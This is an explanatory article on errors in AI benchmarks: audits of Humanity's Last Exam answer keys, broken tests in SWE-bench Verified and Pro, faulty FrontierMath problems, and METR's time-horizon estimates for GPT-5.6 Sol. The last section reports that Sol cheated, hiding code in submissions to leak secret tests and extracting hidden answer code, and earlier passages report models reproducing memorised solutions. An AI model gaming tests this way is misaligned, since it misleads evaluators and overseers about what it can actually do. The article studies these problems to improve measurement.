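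The research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions and published the results in July 2025. Ríos reports that the reviewers, independent experts working with an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's title calls the contradicted answers "likely wrong", and the caution is appropriate because published papers can be wrong too.

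Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its reference solution, and several models attempted it repeatedly. The company's own experts then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged and revising 1,143. Not all of the revised questions had wrong answer keys, since some had faulty wording and others needed repairs only to the reference solution.

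GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the auditors had changed, and other models made similar gains. If the revisions are right, this shows how much the flaws had affected the scores. It is weaker evidence that the revisions are right, because the auditors had seen models' answers, and changing a key to match those answers would raise the models' scores even if the answers were wrong.

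Individual corrections that a reader can check are more convincing. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts it with probability

$$r = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question was what the expected acceptance rate would be if the same model played both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The answer in the original key was less than 1, on the grounds that a graphics chip calculates slightly different numbers for the two roles. Zhai and colleagues rightly say that this is a fact about the hardware rather than the algorithm. But someone who ran the program on a real chip might find that the original answer was correct, so the revised answer depends on reading the question as one about the algorithm.

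The audit team could not settle the other 689 questions. Some relied on unstated assumptions or specialist knowledge that the team lacked, and the experts disagreed on others. A model marked wrong on one of these questions may have made a mistake, but the audit does not show that it did.

### Tests that reject working code

In programming benchmarks, automatic tests usually take the place of a written answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the changed code passes all of them. The tests come from the change that human programmers originally made. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three experts separately checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and filtered out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

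According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined the benchmark because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the remaining failures could have been the fault of either the models or the tests. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

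A coding benchmark's tests should pass every code change that does what the description asks, and no others. The tests are wrong when they fail a correct change or pass an incorrect one.

In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One of these tasks came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one, so models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had various other problems.

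o3's failures alone could not have shown that the tasks were flawed, because poor programming would also have produced failures. OpenAI reached its verdicts by comparing the tests with the descriptions. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had difficulty solving. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and if they were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. Selecting tasks that a model fails is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since a model passes those.

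Some of GPT-5.2's successes were suspicious, because it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter was probably introduced in a particular version of the software, and OpenAI concluded that the model had been trained on the project's release notes. Under further probing, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, in places word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

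About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI audited the benchmark because a similar audit had found problems in the earlier one. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. They had to form a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. The other 445 tasks did not receive this closer review, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

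The engineers and the agents differed most over lenient tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Models' scores also suggest that some passes mean little. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of them:

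$$80.3\% + 34.1\% - 100\% = 14.4\%$$

So at least 14.4% of the tasks are both broken and passed, or at least 7.7% on the agents' lower count. A model might pass a broken task because the test is lenient, or because the model guesses an unstated requirement or already has the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

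OpenAI ran both audits, choosing the tasks and organising the reviews. Finding fault with the tests makes its models' failures look less serious. But it also reported that its model had seen solutions, and it withdrew its own advice. Anyone can check the published examples, such as the missing function name, against the original code.

### Mathematics problems with errors in 42% of them

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. The model being tested submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and another program checks that answer.

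The answer key to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, but it can be very hard to find out which. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the key or the marking program. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before publishing corrected scores.

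The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the changes, with the hardest problems in Tier 4:

| | Corrected | Removed | Left after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In total, 147 of the original 350 problems were faulty. That is 42%, six times the first estimate. Epoch does not say how many had a wrong answer and how many had a faulty question.

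Scores went up for all models, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their ranking stayed much the same. So the old version had been a reasonable guide to which model was better, even though it was a poor guide to how many problems each could solve. This can happen when the errors cost every model about the same number of marks. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, though Epoch made the corrections.)

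A formal proof can remove much of the doubt about an answer. For a separate collection of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, but somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Fifty of the statements came from existing work by Google, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Epoch warns that there may be errors.

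### Three time horizons from the same runs

Scores can also be in doubt when the tests work as intended, if evaluators have to decide whether a way of passing them is legitimate. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length here means the estimated time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

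Sol cheated a great deal. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

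| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

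A simplified example shows why the treatment of cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats its way past the tests in four. If the cheating attempts count as failures, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they are left out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer.

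The ten attempts are the same each time but, as with the drivers at the red light, the number of failures depends on a rule that is not in the record.

Which scoring rule is better depends on what is being measured. A company that wants to know how much software work it can give the model should count cheating as failure, because code that passes its tests by copying the answers is no use to it. Someone testing whether the model can get around restrictions might count the same attempts as successes, but at a different task. METR was measuring the ability to solve tasks within their constraints, so it had good reason for its usual rule.

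Counting every cheat as a failure makes the horizon too short if Sol cheats whenever it sees an opportunity, including on tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts instead makes the horizon too long if Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, because most of those attempts would have failed. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

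All three calculations also depend on detecting the cheating. A successful cheat that METR mistook for an honest solution counts as a success in every row of the table. An evaluator who saw only whether the tests passed could not tell successful cheats from honest solutions, and would have only the figure of over 270 hours.

Although the three figures did not settle how capable Sol was, METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those other results, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions in response to their review, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
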